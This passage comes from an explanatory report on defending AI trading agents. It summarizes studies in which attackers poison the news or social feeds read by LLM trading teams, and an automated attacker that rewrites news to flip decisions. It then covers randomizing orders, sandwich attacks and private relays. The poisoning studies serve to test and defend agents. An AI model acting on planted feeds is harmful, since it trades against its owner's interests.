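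*Contagion on the Trading Floor* (Sua, Dong and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing separate feeds. Its system had one analyst for social media, one for news and one for company fundamentals, and the attacker could reach only social media. The test used GPT-4o-mini and Apple stock for November 2021, and the attacker supplied 15 to 75 percent of the social posts the system read, all strongly negative. The attack lowered a single agent's return for the month by up to 6.2 percentage points. With three analysts reporting to one coordinator, the return fell by up to 4.4 points, and with two coordinators it fell by up to 2.4.

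Two more elaborate designs did even better. In one, a coordinator looked only for good news, another only for bad news, and a third combined their assessments. Its worst loss was 1.3 points. In the other, three coordinators each compared a different pair of feeds, and a fourth gave less weight to outliers. Its worst loss was 1.1 points. The designs ranked in roughly the same order when the researchers switched to a small Qwen model from Alibaba.

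These figures come from one stock in one month. They compare each design's return under attack with its own return without one, so a team that seldom trades would also score well. The attacker spread negative sentiment rather than a specific false claim, so the study shows that clean feeds can dilute a poisoned one, but not that an agent can use them to establish whether an event happened.

In a larger comparison, *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (Na, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found no arrangement that was always safe. The tests covered bitcoin and four large American stocks on 61 trading days in early 2026, after the models' training data ended. Three analysts covered the market, social media and news, and the attacker replaced a tenth of the news articles. An attack counted as successful only if the system switched to the action the attacker had chosen. With GPT-4.1, the results depended heavily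 on which action the attacker chose.

| How three analysts reach a decision | Attacker wants a sale | Attacker wants a purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.7% | 44.2% |
| Analysts revise their reports after reading one another's, then combine them | 1.7% | 14.2% |
| Reports pass along a chain | 5.2% | 41.6% |
| One decision agent reads all three reports | 5.6% | 23.6% |

Majority voting fails when the honest analysts disagree. On 44.6 percent of the days when an attacker could force a purchase, at least one honest analyst already favored buying, so misleading one other analyst was enough for a majority. With two poisoned channels, the success rate rose to 68.7 percent. Before trading costs, the voting system beat holding the assets by 12.3 percentage points, but the news attack that pushed it to buy cut that lead to 0.3 points.

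The studies disagree about which design is best. A central aggregator was the safest design in Wang and Saxena's test, but a central decision agent was the easiest to push into a sale in Na and colleagues' test. Discussion among analysts gave no protection in Wang and Saxena's test. In Na and colleagues' test, having analysts revise their reports after reading each other's work protected best against forced purchases, but with the Qwen model it had the highest attack success rate for forced sales, at 29.0 percent.

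Some of this disagreement comes from how the studies were run. Wang and Saxena counted any change of action, used one strong fake at a time and ran a smaller model. The team designs also differed, since the trader in their debate read the whole discussion, while the analysts in the other study submitted revised reports. The evidence favors a team over a single model in most cases, though debate was a clear exception in one study. An owner would still need to test any layout on their own model and market before adopting it.

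In *AutoRedTrader*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested comparing news with price history as a defense. Their attacking program made small changes to real bitcoin news, such as reversing a trend or altering a number, and learned which changes affected the agent's decisions. It could also alter the agent's instructions, which someone who can only post online could not do. Over 60 trading days in 2023, the attack changed 26.67 percent of decisions. When the researchers gave the agent a summary of recent returns, volatility and losses, along with what had happened after similar periods earlier, the share of decisions changed fell to 18.33 percent.

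That is a fall from 16 changed decisions to 11, which could easily be chance. The share of planted items in the news the agent retrieved also fell, from 69 to 42 percent. That drop is proportionally larger than the drop in successful attacks, so the agent may have read less false news without becoming better at resisting it. The price summary could help the agent check a claim about a trend, but not a report of an arrest an hour ago, because last month's prices can't reflect it.

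### What published designs check

Few published descriptions of trading agents include any outside check. Wang and Saxena's earlier study, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, reviewed 15 academic designs and found none that described recording where a report came from or requiring a second source before trading. Seven had no relevant control, six combined opinions through methods such as voting or debate, and two relied on selected or simulated inputs. The review covers academic papers, so commercial agents may do more.

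The same study replayed four real hoaxes to three newer models, each of which held 300 shares. All three sold everything in response to the false Emulex release. GPT-5.6 Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions on the 2013 White House report and a 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon, and in 307 of those replies it wrote that the news needed confirmation. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold at least 90 percent of the time on both reports. A model's caution is useful, but the agent still needs a way to look for confirmation.

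All four hoaxes would probably have passed a check of the source's name, because they came through a hacked news account, fake verified accounts and a press-release wire. Wang and Saxena simulated a market of 400 agents and assumed that a working check would find no second source for the fake headline. When the check worked, the crash disappeared. When it failed for half of the agents, for instance because a second outlet had copied the first, the market still crashed in 88 percent of runs.

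### The price of waiting

If the example account waits ten minutes to check a second source before each of its 250 news orders a year, it loses $258 of edge. If the second source carries one in six planted reports, the check reduces false trades from 12 to 2, and those two cost $150. The total cost is $408, compared with $900 for an account that trades on every report immediately.

| Annual cost of each policy | Half-life of 30 minutes | Half-life of 30 seconds |
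|---|---|---|
| Trade on every report at once | $900 | $900 |
| Wait ten minutes for a second source | $408 | $1,400 |
| Ignore unverified news | $750 | $750 |

When the edge has a half-life of 30 seconds, the wait eliminates all $1,250 of it on these orders, and placing them still costs money, so the agent would do better to ignore the news. Waiting is better than ignoring the news only if the half-life is longer than about 11 minutes.

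The check costs $258 a year and stops five in six false reports. At $75 per false report, it saves more than it costs only if the account sees more than about four a year. If each false report cost only $20, stopping ten a year would save $200, which is less than the check costs, so the account would do better to trade at once.

A second outlet that copies the first is worse than no second source, because the delay costs the account money and it still makes all 12 false trades, for a total cost of $1,158. If the second outlet is slow and carries only 80 percent of true reports within ten minutes, the account misses 50 good trades and the total cost rises from $408 to $506.

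Checks inside the agent take time too. Wang and Saxena timed TradingAgents, a popular open-source design with analysts, researchers and a risk team, and its fastest configuration took more than four minutes per decision. A four-minute delay would cost the example account about $110 a year on its news orders if their edge has a half-life of 30 minutes. With a half-life of 30 seconds, less than half a percent of the edge would remain after the delay.

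An agent that learns of events from web articles may have little edge left by the time it reads them. In *Track or Follow?*, the correlation between the system's readings and abnormal returns was 0.119 over the session of the event and the next one, but only 0.023 when returns were measured from the first trade after the article appeared. Such an agent would give up little profit by waiting to check an article, or by ignoring it entirely.

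An owner can reduce the cost by making the agent wait only when it has to. Looking up a filing takes seconds. If filings immediately confirmed 100 of the 250 reports, the cost of delay would fall from $258 to about $155.

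## Randomizing the size and timing of orders

An agent that has checked its news and decided to trade can still lose money if other traders know its habits. It can make itself harder to predict by randomly varying the size and timing of its orders, but this raises its trading costs and delays some trades.

### How a routine gives an agent away

Three wallets on Base each spent a similar amount of ether about every two minutes, and lost money to a bot that could not see their pending orders. Completed trades on Base are public, so anyone could learn the routine from them. Heimbach and colleagues list three consecutive rounds in which the bot bought a token one or two blocks before the wallet did and sold it one or two blocks after. Base adds a block every two seconds, so the bot held each token for about six seconds. It spent about a hundredth as much as the wallet and gained 5 to 7 percent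 per round, because the wallet's purchase pushed up the price of a thinly traded token.

The wallet's routine varied somewhat, but this did not protect it. It bought a different token each time, and its largest purchase was 40 percent bigger than its smallest. It waited about 130 seconds after the first purchase and 112 seconds after the second. The bot still bought within four seconds of each order, so it may have followed other steps in the wallet's routine as well as the timing.

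Predicting orders was less reliable than seeing them in advance. The bot had a success rate of 51 percent, compared with 99 percent for an earlier bot on Base that probably exploited a leak of pending transactions. Two other bots, active in the spring of 2026, also attacked wallets that traded in regular patterns. They made a gross profit of $941 from 1,448 attacks, and blockchain fees took much of it. But they matched their victims' fee settings so closely that they may have seen some of the orders in advance.

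### Why a predictable order reveals what a trader knows

The bot on Base profited from knowing when an order would come. An order can also reveal what a trader thinks an asset is worth. Yang and Zhu (2020) analyze this problem in *Back-Running* by extending a 1985 model by the economist Albert Kyle.

The model has two rounds of trading. In its simplest version, one informed trader knows that an asset's true value differs from its price by an amount f. Noise traders buy and sell for unrelated reasons. A market maker sees only the total of all orders and sets the price to the asset's expected value given that total, so the informed trader can partly hide among the noise traders. After the first round, each of J anticipatory traders receives a signal s of the informed trader's order x:

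s = x + ε

The term ε is a random error. In the second round, the anticipatory traders trade alongside the informed trader.

Suppose the informed trader follows a fixed rule, x = βf, such as buying 100 shares for every dollar the stock is underpriced. Anyone who knows the rule and sees an order for 300 shares can infer that the stock is underpriced by $3. The anticipatory traders then buy in the second round too, which raises the price before the informed trader has finished buying.

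The informed trader can prevent this by adding a random amount z that averages zero:

x = βf + z

An order for 300 shares might now reflect a $3 gap, or a smaller gap plus a large random purchase. If ten anticipatory traders see the order exactly, the best amount of noise makes up about 45 percent of the order's variance. The traders should then attribute only 55 percent of the order to information and, under the same rule, estimate a gap of about $1.64.

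An informed trader can profit by deliberately trading the wrong amount. Suppose the anticipatory traders believed that the informed trader never added noise. The informed trader could then sell a little in the first round, wait for them to sell too, and buy from them cheaply in the second. If they see orders clearly enough, this earns more in the second round than it costs in the first, so they would be wrong to keep that belief. In the model's equilibrium, the informed trader expects the same total profit from every possible first order, so it loses nothing by choosing among them at random.

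Yang and Zhu derive the best amount of noise for a single informed trader:

σz² / σu² = (J − 4θ) / (g(J + 1)) − 1 / (1 + 4θ/J + ηg²)

Here σz² is the variance of the added noise and σu² is the variance of the noise traders' orders in the first round. θ is the variance of the signal error divided by σu², η is the variance of noise trading in the second round divided by σu², and g is 1 + (1 + 4θ) / (J + 1). If the right-hand side is zero or negative, the trader should add no noise. The table shows the formula's results when noise trading is equally variable in both rounds (η = 1).

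| Anticipatory traders | Random share of the first order's variance, if they see it exactly | Signal error above which noise no longer helps (standard deviation, as a multiple of σu) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 0.18 |
| 3 | 35% | 0.59 |
| 10 | 45% | 1.20 |

If one observer is watching an informed trader, randomizing helps only if the observer sees the order almost exactly, and even then only a little noise is worthwhile. With ten observers, randomizing helps even if each has only a rough idea of the order, because the trader has more competitors to mislead.

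Noise is also unnecessary if there are few observers and the second round offers little profit to protect. An agent is in roughly this position if it completes its trade in a single order and makes no related trades afterward.

Yang and Zhu caution that their model is highly stylized, with only two rounds and a fixed amount of noise trading. It also assumes that the anticipatory traders know the informed trader's rule, which they would need time to learn in practice.

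The idea of trading randomly to hide information comes from research on company insiders. *Public Disclosure and Dissimulation of Insider Trades* (Huddart, Hughes and Levine, 2001) models an insider who must publish each trade afterward, so everyone learns the exact order. In the model's only equilibrium, the insider adds random noise to the orders, which sometimes means trading against their own information. The insider still earns less than without disclosure, so random trading reduces the loss from disclosure but doesn't eliminate it.

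### Faster observers and smaller traders

In Yang and Zhu's model, anticipatory traders act no faster than the informed trader. In *Trading Large Orders in the Presence of Multiple High-Frequency Anticipatory Traders*, Xu and Cheng (2024) let anticipatory traders make an extra trade before the informed trader's second order arrives. Some of these fast traders keep buying alongside the informed trader. Others buy early and sell when the second order arrives, much as the bot on Base did.

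When fast traders keep buying, the informed trader should add more noise than against slower traders, even when the fast traders' signals are less accurate. Xu and Cheng recommend randomizing whenever there are more than three fast traders. They consider it unnecessary only if there are three or fewer, all of them sell back what they bought, and the market has plenty of other high-speed trading. This advice assumes reasonably accurate signals, because very poor signals also make noise unnecessary in their model. Fast traders who sell back can even raise the informed trader's profit, because they supply the asset when the informed trader wants to buy it.

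An agent's owner will rarely know how many firms are watching, but can estimate how large the agent's orders are compared with the rest of the market. *Strategic Execution in the Presence of an Uninformed Arbitrageur* (Moallemi, Park and Van Roy, 2008) shows why relative size matters, using a model in which a trader must sell a position within a fixed number of periods. An arbitrageur tries to infer the size of the position from price movements, then profits by selling first and buying back later.

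The best strategy depends on relative volume, which is the arbitrageur's uncertainty about the trader's position relative to the usual amount of other trading per period. When relative volume is low, the arbitrageur can't distinguish the trader's sales from ordinary noise, so the trader can ignore the arbitrageur and sell in equal slices, which have the smallest effect on the price. When relative volume is high, the first slices reveal the plan, and equal slices can cost up to twice as much as the best strategy, which is to sell nearly everything in the last two periods. That strategy costs about 75 percent as much as selling everything at once, so equal slices can cost more than an immediate sale.

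This result fits Yang and Zhu's finding that noise is unnecessary when signals are poor, because small orders in a busy market produce poor signals. But Moallemi and colleagues' trader adds no random noise to its orders even when relative volume is high. It hides by trading late and by adjusting to random price movements, selling faster when the arbitrageur's estimate becomes accurate and more slowly when the estimate is wrong. An agent that places a whole $2,500 trade as one order has no early slices that could reveal the rest of the trade. It can still reveal a pattern across many trades, as the wallets on Base did.

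### What regular trading costs large investors

Sağlam (2020), in *Order anticipation around predictable trades*, measured the cost of predictability in more than 20,000 large orders for heavily traded American stocks. The orders came from 146 investors, mostly institutions, between January 2011 and March 2012. A single broker split them into more than 2.5 million smaller trades. Sağlam measured how much the smaller trades varied in size and spacing, and how closely the quantity traded tracked the time elapsed.

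More regular orders cost more. The median order cost 2.7 basis points, measured as the gap between its average price and the price at the start. An order that was one standard deviation more regular than average cost another 1.6 to 1.8 basis points, after adjusting for other influences on cost. On the average order of about $1 million, that adds $160 to $180.

This correlation could have other causes, since an investor might trade mechanically when conditions are difficult. Sağlam therefore looked at two events that made orders harder to anticipate: a ban on sending orders to exchanges without a broker's risk checks, and an increase in noise trading. Regularity raised costs less in both cases, which suggests that anticipatory traders caused at least part of the extra cost.

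Some patterns are strong enough for people to spot. On July 19, 2012, the prices of Coca-Cola, IBM, McDonald's and Apple moved in identical patterns. Coca-Cola's price rose and fell in alternating half-hours, possibly because a program was trading on a schedule. One expected low came a few minutes early, and Sağlam suggests that other traders had anticipated it.

Yang and Zhu summarize two studies that directly observed fast traders around large orders. One, van Kervel and Menkveld (2019), used data on four institutions and ten high-frequency traders in Sweden. Some of the fast traders at first took the other side of an institution's order. If the order went on for a long time, they switched to trading in the same direction as the institution, and prices then moved further and did not come back. This suggests that fast traders anticipate short orders less than long ones.

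Korajczyk and Murphy (2019) found that when an institution traded in Canada, fast traders did significantly more unusual trading in the same direction as the institution than against it. Institutions' trading costs fell after a rule change made electronic messages more expensive and reduced high-frequency trading. The fall in costs is stronger evidence of harm than the trading pattern, because fast traders might be reacting to the same news as the institutions.

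Predictability can also lower costs. If buyers know that a seller has no special information, they worry less about getting a bad deal and may offer better prices. Economists call this sunshine trading. Sağlam cites a study that found this effect when oil funds made large trades on a known schedule, but Sağlam found no sign of it among the uninformed orders in the stock data. An agent that trades on news would gain little from announcing its plans, because other traders would suspect it had information they lacked.

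### The price of random sizes and delays

Suppose an order of size q moves the price by kq. The trader pays that extra amount on q units, so the cost of the price movement is kq². If n orders have an average size m and a standard deviation s, their expected total cost is

n × k × (m² + s²) = n × k × m² × (1 + c²)

where c = s/m is the coefficient of variation. Equal orders would cost n × k × m², so random sizes multiply the cost by 1 + c². Large orders add more to the cost than small ones save.

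| Coefficient of variation, c | Extra cost of price movements |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 25% |
| 1.0 | 100% |

For the example account, drawing each order size uniformly at random from about $335 to $4,665 would keep the average at $2,500 and give c = 0.5. Halving c cuts the extra cost to a quarter, so small variations in size add little cost.

The formula assumes that the price recovers before the next order, which is reasonable for an account that makes about four trades a day. The penalty is smaller for slices of one large order whose effect on the price lasts. In Moallemi and colleagues' price model without an arbitrageur, 20 random slices with c = 0.5 would cost only about 1.2 percent more than 20 equal ones, because most of the cost comes from the total quantity sold, which random slicing doesn't change.

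Random sizes also keep the agent from trading more when it is more confident. The example account's average edge stays the same because it doesn't size its orders by confidence, but an agent that earns most of its profit from a few strong signals would lose more.

Random delays reduce an agent's edge in the same way as waiting for a second source. If the agent waits between 0 and 105 seconds before each order, with every delay equally likely, the account loses about $100 a year when the edge has a half-life of 30 minutes. With a half-life of 30 seconds, it would lose about $3,120, which is more than its net income. An agent with such a short-lived edge can vary its order sizes, but it would lose money overall if it varied its timing by that much.

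A random delay of up to 12 seconds would cost the account only about $12 a year at the longer half-life. It would keep the account from trading exactly on the minute, but the gaps between the Base wallet's purchases already differed by 18 seconds. A bot could also buy early and hold the token until the order arrived, in which case random timing would expose it to more price risk but might not stop it.

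### Drawing the random numbers

The language model can choose what to buy, but ordinary code should set each order's size and delay with a random number generator. In Yang and Zhu's model, the added noise has no connection to what the trader knows. A language model that has just read good news about a company might pick a larger "random" order, so the order would still reveal its opinion. Anyone who can plant text for the agent to read might also influence the size or delay it picks.

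A language model's choices can also be highly repeatable. Wang and Saxena's agent made the same decision in every run when it was not under attack, and Ross and colleagues' more capable models tended to trade alike. These tests measured trading decisions rather than random numbers, so they are only indirect evidence. But they suggest that an observer could learn a lot about the agent's next order by running the same model on the same public news.

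Ordinary code can produce predictable numbers. Many generators start from a value called a seed, and anyone who knows the seed and the method can reproduce the whole sequence. If an agent uses the time or the latest block number as its seed, an observer can easily guess it. The secure generator built into most operating systems avoids this problem. The code should draw a new number for each order, because an observer can learn a repeating list.

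### Whether the example account should randomize

Suppose anticipatory traders take $500 a year from the example account, or 2 basis points of each order, and randomizing prevents three quarters of that loss. Suppose also that $600 of the account's $2,000 in ordinary trading costs comes from its own orders moving the price.

| | Without randomizing | With randomizing |
|---|---|---|
| Losses to anticipatory traders | $500 | $125 |
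| Extra price movement from random sizes (c = 0.5) | $0 | $150 |
| Edge lost to random delays of 0 to 105 seconds | $0 | $100 |
| Total per year | $500 | $375 |

Randomizing gains the account $125 a year. It would break even if anticipatory traders took about $333, and lose money if they took less. The gain also depends on stopping three quarters of the loss, which may be optimistic given how well the bot on Base coped with irregular orders. If randomizing stopped only half of the loss, the account would gain nothing.

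The assumed loss of $500 is close to what Sağlam's results would imply for the account. An extra 1.6 to 1.8 basis points on 1,000 orders of $2,500 comes to $400 to $450 a year. But Sağlam's average order was 400 times larger and made up about 1.8 percent of the trading in the stock while it was under way. A $2,500 order in the same market would make up less than 0.005 percent. Few firms would find it worth detecting, because trading ahead of it would earn them almost nothing. When Yang and Zhu apply their model to American stocks, they treat orders from retail investors as the noise that hides institutions.

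An account of this size can therefore probably skip randomizing its orders in heavily traded stocks. The exception is an agent that trades in step with many others, for example because they run the same model with the same instructions. Their combined orders could be large enough to attract anticipatory traders, and each owner would see only one small account. Small random changes in size would do little to hide the combined order, because they would mostly cancel out across accounts. Random delays would help more by spreading the orders over time.

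In a thinly traded token, even a small order can move the price substantially. The wallets on Base spent less than a tenth of an ether at a time, yet each purchase moved the price enough to give the bot a profit of several percent. An agent in such a market has more reason to randomize, but random sizes also cost more because each order moves the price more. Smaller orders would reduce both the price movement and the profit available to a bot.

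## Sending transactions through private relays

Random sizes and delays don't help when others can read an order before it executes, as they can in Ethereum's public mempool. An agent can keep its orders out of the mempool by using a private relay, a service that passes transactions directly to the companies that assemble blocks. Agents that trade stocks through a broker don't face this problem, so from here on the example account trades tokens on Ethereum.

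### How a sandwich attack works

Many blockchain exchanges have no list of buyers and sellers. Traders swap one token for another with a pool, and a formula sets the price. In a constant-product pool, the amounts x and y of the two tokens satisfy

x × y = k

where k stays the same during a trade, apart from fees. Each purchase of ether leaves less ether in the pool, so the next unit costs more.

Suppose a pool holds 10 million USDC and 4,000 ether, which puts the price of ether at $2,500. The account spends 2,500 USDC on ether, and a bot trades before and after the purchase. The table leaves out fees.

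| Step | USDC in pool | Ether in pool | Trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10,000,000 | 4,000.00 | |
| Bot buys | 10,050,384 | 3,979.95 | $50,384 for 20.05 ether |
| Account buys | 10,052,884 | 3,978.96 | $2,500 for 0.9898 ether |
| Bot sells | 10,002,475 | 3,999.01 | 20.05 ether for $50,409 |

Without the bot, the account would have received 0.9998 ether. Instead it gets 1 percent less, losing about $25 to the bot.

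Pool fees can make the attack unprofitable, because the bot pays them on both of its much larger trades. A fee of 0.01 percent would cost it about $10 and leave $15. A fee of 0.05 percent would cost about $50, twice what the bot gains. More generally, an order of size q raises the price by a fraction of about 2q/x, where x is the pool's holding of the token the trader pays with. A bot that first spends a small amount a therefore earns about 2aq/x and pays 2af in fees, where f is the fee rate. Before blockchain fees, the attack is profitable only if

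q / x > f

A $2,500 order is therefore a poor target in a deep pool with ordinary fees and a good one in a thinly traded token.

### Limiting the loss with slippage tolerance

The bot in the example stopped at $50,384 because the account had set a slippage tolerance of 1 percent. Slippage tolerance is the worst price, relative to the quoted one, at which an order may still execute. If the bot had bought more, the account's order would have failed and the bot would have had no price rise to sell into. The most a sandwich can take is therefore roughly

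largest loss = tolerance × order size

With a 1 percent slippage limit, a $2,500 order can lose $25, five times its $5 edge. Some traders set no limit. Heimbach and colleagues describe 413 sandwiched swaps on Base that would have executed at any price.

A tighter tolerance reduces the possible loss, but more orders fail because prices also move for ordinary reasons between the quote and the trade. The next table estimates this trade-off for the example account. It assumes that bots sandwich 50 of the account's 1,000 orders and take the full tolerance each time, and that each failed order means $3 of missed profit. It also assumes that price changes over one 12-second block follow a normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 0.04 percent for an asset about as volatile as ether and 0.3 percent for a much more volatile token.

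| Tolerance | Largest loss per order | Orders that fail (ether / volatile token) | Annual cost (ether / volatile token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $2.50 | 0.6% / 37% | $144 / $1,233 |
| 0.2% | $5.00 | almost none / 25% | $250 / $1,007 |
| 0.5% | $12.50 | almost none / 5% | $625 / $768 |
| 1.0% | $25.00 | almost none / almost none | $1,250 / $1,251 |

For ether, a tolerance of 0.1 percent cuts the cost by almost 90 percent. For the volatile token, even the best setting in the table costs $768 a year, because a tolerance tight enough to deter bots also blocks many good trades.

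Real prices jump more often than a normal distribution implies, so more orders would fail at the wider settings. The orders that fail also tend to be good trades. A purchase fails when the price has just risen, often because other traders have read the same good news. But a bot must pay blockchain fees, so a tight tolerance may make many attacks not worth attempting.

A transaction sent through the public mempool usually costs its sender a fee even if it fails. Some relays avoid this by leaving failed transactions out of the block, which makes a tight tolerance cheaper to use. Flashbots Protect does this by default, according to Flashbots' *Settings Guide*. MEV Blocker, a competing relay, does it on several settings but not by default.

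### Who can still see a private transaction

A private transaction is hidden from the public until its block is published, but several companies can read it before then. The agent's software, which writes and signs the order, and any trading app it uses have access to the order first. The relay then receives the whole signed transaction and forwards it to block builders, companies that assemble transactions into candidate blocks and have to read each one to place it. Builders bid for the right to add the next block, and the validator whose turn it is usually picks the highest bid.

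Users have to trust builders not to trade ahead of them or pass their orders on, according to Flashbots' *Quick Start*. CoW DAO's *MEV Blocker Endpoints* says builders can read transactions even on MEV Blocker's "full privacy" setting. Builders have a reason not to abuse that trust, since a builder that loses access to a relay's orders may struggle to win blocks, as Vinyas and Janicot (2025) point out in *Private MEV Protection RPCs*.

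A private transaction can also end up in the public mempool by accident. Flashbots warns that the MetaMask wallet may resend a pending transaction publicly if the user switches relays before it is confirmed. An agent could also expose a slow transaction by retrying it through an ordinary connection. Flashbots also offers an optional setting that sends some transactions to the public mempool on purpose, because about 10 percent of Ethereum blocks contain no private transactions.

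Hiding an order from more builders makes it slower. By default, Flashbots sends an order only to its own builder and drops it after 25 blocks, or about five minutes. In recent data from Heimbach and colleagues, that builder and two partners in a system called BuilderNet produced about a quarter of all blocks. Even if all three received the order, it would wait about four blocks on average. Compared with a one-block wait, that would cost the example account about $70 a year. Flashbots' fast mode is quicker because it sends orders to every registered builder, but it requires trusting more companies.

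### Auctions that show orders to searchers

Many relays also run order-flow auctions, which pay users for showing their orders to other traders. When a user's large purchase pushes up a token's price in one pool, another trader can profit by buying the token elsewhere and selling it into that pool. This is called back-running, and it doesn't worsen the user's price because it happens after the user's trade. The relay shows details of pending orders to searchers, who run programs that look for these opportunities. Searchers bid for the right to back-run an order, and the user typically receives 90 percent of the winning bid as a rebate.

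The same details could help a searcher carry out a sandwich attack, so relays limit which details they share or which searchers receive them. By default, Flashbots Protect reveals which pool an order will use but hides the amount and direction, as Flashbots' *Searching on MEV-Share* explains. Its fast mode also gives full details to searchers whose programs run inside secure hardware designed to keep those details from leaking, according to Flashbots' *Enabling TEE searching for Protect fast mode*.

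MEV Blocker mixes real orders with fake ones. A searcher who trades ahead of a fake order may be left holding tokens because there is no victim whose trade would raise their price. According to MEV Blocker's *Order flow auction*, the relay also removes the slippage tolerance, so searchers don't know how far they could push the price, and withholds orders that are unlikely to attract a back-run. MEV Blocker's *Customize transaction sharing* says that orders placed by more complex trading systems may still be distinguishable from the fakes, so users can share those orders with only a chosen group of searchers.

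A third relay, Blink, shows complete orders, but only to searchers it has approved. Its protection depends on whether Blink chooses those searchers well and notices if one cheats. Merkle worked the same way until it merged with Blink in 2026.

Rebates are usually small. In its first three years, Flashbots Protect handled $43 billion of trades and its users earned 313 ether in refunds, according to Flashbots. With ether at $2,500, that is about 5 cents on a $2,500 order, or $45 a year for the example account. Two sandwich attacks at a 1 percent tolerance would cost more than that. Both Flashbots and MEV Blocker let users hide order details from searchers. An agent should probably hide them when trading thinly traded tokens, which often trade in only one pool, so there is little to gain from back-running.

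### Attacks on protected orders

Heimbach and colleagues looked for sandwich attacks on protected orders across six blockchains from July 2023 to June 2026. On Ethereum, they counted only swaps that had not appeared in the public mempool. The other blockchains protect orders through their design, for example by having no public mempool. The study includes only bots that made at least 100 attacks, profited from at least 60 percent of them and used at least a quarter of their trades for attacks, so it misses occasional attackers.

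| Blockchain | Attacks | Bots | Profit after fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solana | 28.0 million | 8,631 | $345.2 million |
| Tron | 38,567 | 12 | $642,542 |
| Ethereum | 30,607 | 7 | $254,566 |
| Base | 1,889 | 4 | $2,416 |
| Arbitrum | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| Monad | 0 | 0 | $0 |

Similar code and shared funding suggest that one operator ran all seven of the Ethereum bots. They made $622,358 before fees. About 8 percent of their attacks lost money, compared with 1 percent of attacks in the public mempool. Their trades typically landed dozens of transactions away from the victim's, so other traders could move the price in between.

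Heimbach and colleagues found no sign that a particular builder was leaking orders. However, 62.7 percent of the victims' orders appeared in the records of at least one order-flow auction. The true share may be higher because those records are incomplete. This doesn't prove that the auctions caused the attacks. If about two thirds of all protected swaps pass through auctions, then two thirds of victims would have done so even if the auctions were harmless. (One of the authors works at Flashbots, which runs one of these auctions and supplied the data on Blink.)

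Some victims' orders went through more than one auction. Each auction may reveal too little for an attack, but an observer who combines the details may learn enough. An agent can reduce this risk by sending each order through only one relay and checking that its wallet or trading app doesn't add others.

Many victims probably had little chance of a rebate in return for this exposure. Heimbach and colleagues checked 31,259 of the victims' orders for a potentially profitable back-run and ruled one out for 62 percent. After estimated blockchain fees, they found a profitable back-run using a second pool for the same two tokens in only 1.5 percent of cases.

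Private orders on Ethereum can also become public when the network discards a block, usually because it arrived too late. Anyone who received the block can read the transactions in it, which then have to wait for another block. Of 56,730 private swaps exposed this way, bots sandwiched 2,875, or 5.1 percent. A relay can't prevent this, but a tight slippage tolerance limits the loss.

Solana has no public mempool and sends transactions to a small group of upcoming validators. Until early 2025, a disproportionate share of attacks happened in blocks produced by certain validators. That pattern faded after several organizations cut off support for suspected validators, but the attacks continued. Users of a few trading apps then made up a growing share of the victims. One app, Axiom, accounted for at least 37 percent of victims from the second quarter of 2025 onward. Almost all of its victims'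 transactions carried a setting meant to prevent front-running, but the setting covers only one of the routes to a validator. The apps may be leaking orders, or their users may trade more of the thinly traded tokens that bots target.

Tron has a public mempool but processes transactions in order of arrival, so bots there probably win by being faster than their victims. The bots on Base, described earlier, probably relied on a leak of pending transactions or on predictable trading. The lack of attacks on Arbitrum and Monad is encouraging, but their designs resemble those of Base and Solana, and Monad had been running for only seven months when the study ended.

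### The risk per trade

To tell from these counts how likely an attack is, we also need the total number of protected trades. *Sandwiched and Silent* (Mancino and Rezzoli, 2025) provides those totals for Ethereum in November and December 2024. Bots sandwiched 123,030 of about 3.65 million public swaps (about 1 in 30) and 3,126 of about 8.77 million private ones (about 1 in 2,800).

The benefit of a relay is probably smaller than this comparison suggests, because private swaps likely include many by professional traders and bots, which are harder to exploit than ordinary users. Another error likely makes the benefit look too small. Heimbach and colleagues found far fewer private attacks in the same period, partly because gaps in the mempool records had made some public orders look private.

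The discarded blocks exposed orders whose senders had chosen privacy, and the attack rate of 5.1 percent suggests that such orders would face a substantial risk if sent publicly. But the rate will vary widely between tokens, and Heimbach and colleagues found that the daily number of attacks in the public mempool has fallen sharply since late 2024. Attacks there fell partly because traders moved to private relays, as the public mempool's share of swaps dropped from 60 percent in mid-2023 to less than 20 percent in mid-2026.

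Mancino and Rezzoli estimate that the median victim of a private attack lost $26.85, close to the example account's $25. Many victims in the public mempool may not notice losses of this size. Only 37 percent of public-mempool victims switched to private routing within 60 days of their first attack, although most kept trading.

### Speed, reliability and price

The main published comparison of relays is by Vinyas and Janicot, but its data are almost two years old. From December 6, 2024, to January 16, 2025, they sent 273 transactions, including 120 swaps, through four relays at the same time.

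| Relay | Average delay in blocks | Price compared with MEV Blocker | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEV Blocker | 1.34 | – | 85% |
| Flashbots Protect | 1.49 | 21 basis points worse | 84% |
| Blink | 1.56 | 9 basis points worse | 84% |
| Merkle | 1.86 | 9 basis points worse | 70% |

MEV Blocker came first on nearly every measure in Vinyas and Janicot's test, but both worked for CoW DAO, which co-created the relay and held a stake in it at the time. That connection doesn't make the results wrong. In January 2026, SMG, a division of the blockchain company Consensys, announced that it had bought the relay (SMG, 2026).

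Some of the results are also inconsistent. The text gives success rates above 90 percent for every relay except Merkle, which it puts at 74 percent, while the summary table gives the lower figures shown here. MEV Blocker's rebates averaged 0.0035 ether per swap. The average for Flashbots is 0.00088 ether in one table and 0.0016 in another. Blink and Merkle paid no rebates in the test. The 43 swaps between ether and USDC produced no back-runs on any relay, so an agent that trades only heavily traded pairs should expect little from rebates.

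The price differences are weak evidence. A gap of 21 basis points would wipe out the example account's edge, but only the Flashbots result was statistically significant, and only at the 10 percent level. The design may also have favored the fastest relay, because four copies of each swap went out together, and in a thinly traded pool the first to execute would worsen the price for the rest.

The relays' delays range from about 16 to 22 seconds, and the difference between the fastest and slowest would cost the example account about $12 a year. But the test didn't include the public mempool, where orders also have to wait for a block, so it doesn't show how much delay a relay adds.

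There is little newer evidence. MEV Blocker's documentation still presents the same benchmark. QuickNode's sales page, *Flashbots Protect*, claims that more than 75 percent of transactions enter the next block and more than 97 percent enter one of the next three.

### Whether the example account should use a relay

This example assumes that, at a slippage tolerance of 1 percent, bots would sandwich 5 percent of the account's orders if they went through the public mempool and 0.5 percent if they went through a relay. The relay rate is more than ten times the one implied by Mancino and Rezzoli's data, to allow for the professional traders in those data. The example also assumes that the relay delays each order by one block, or 12 seconds.

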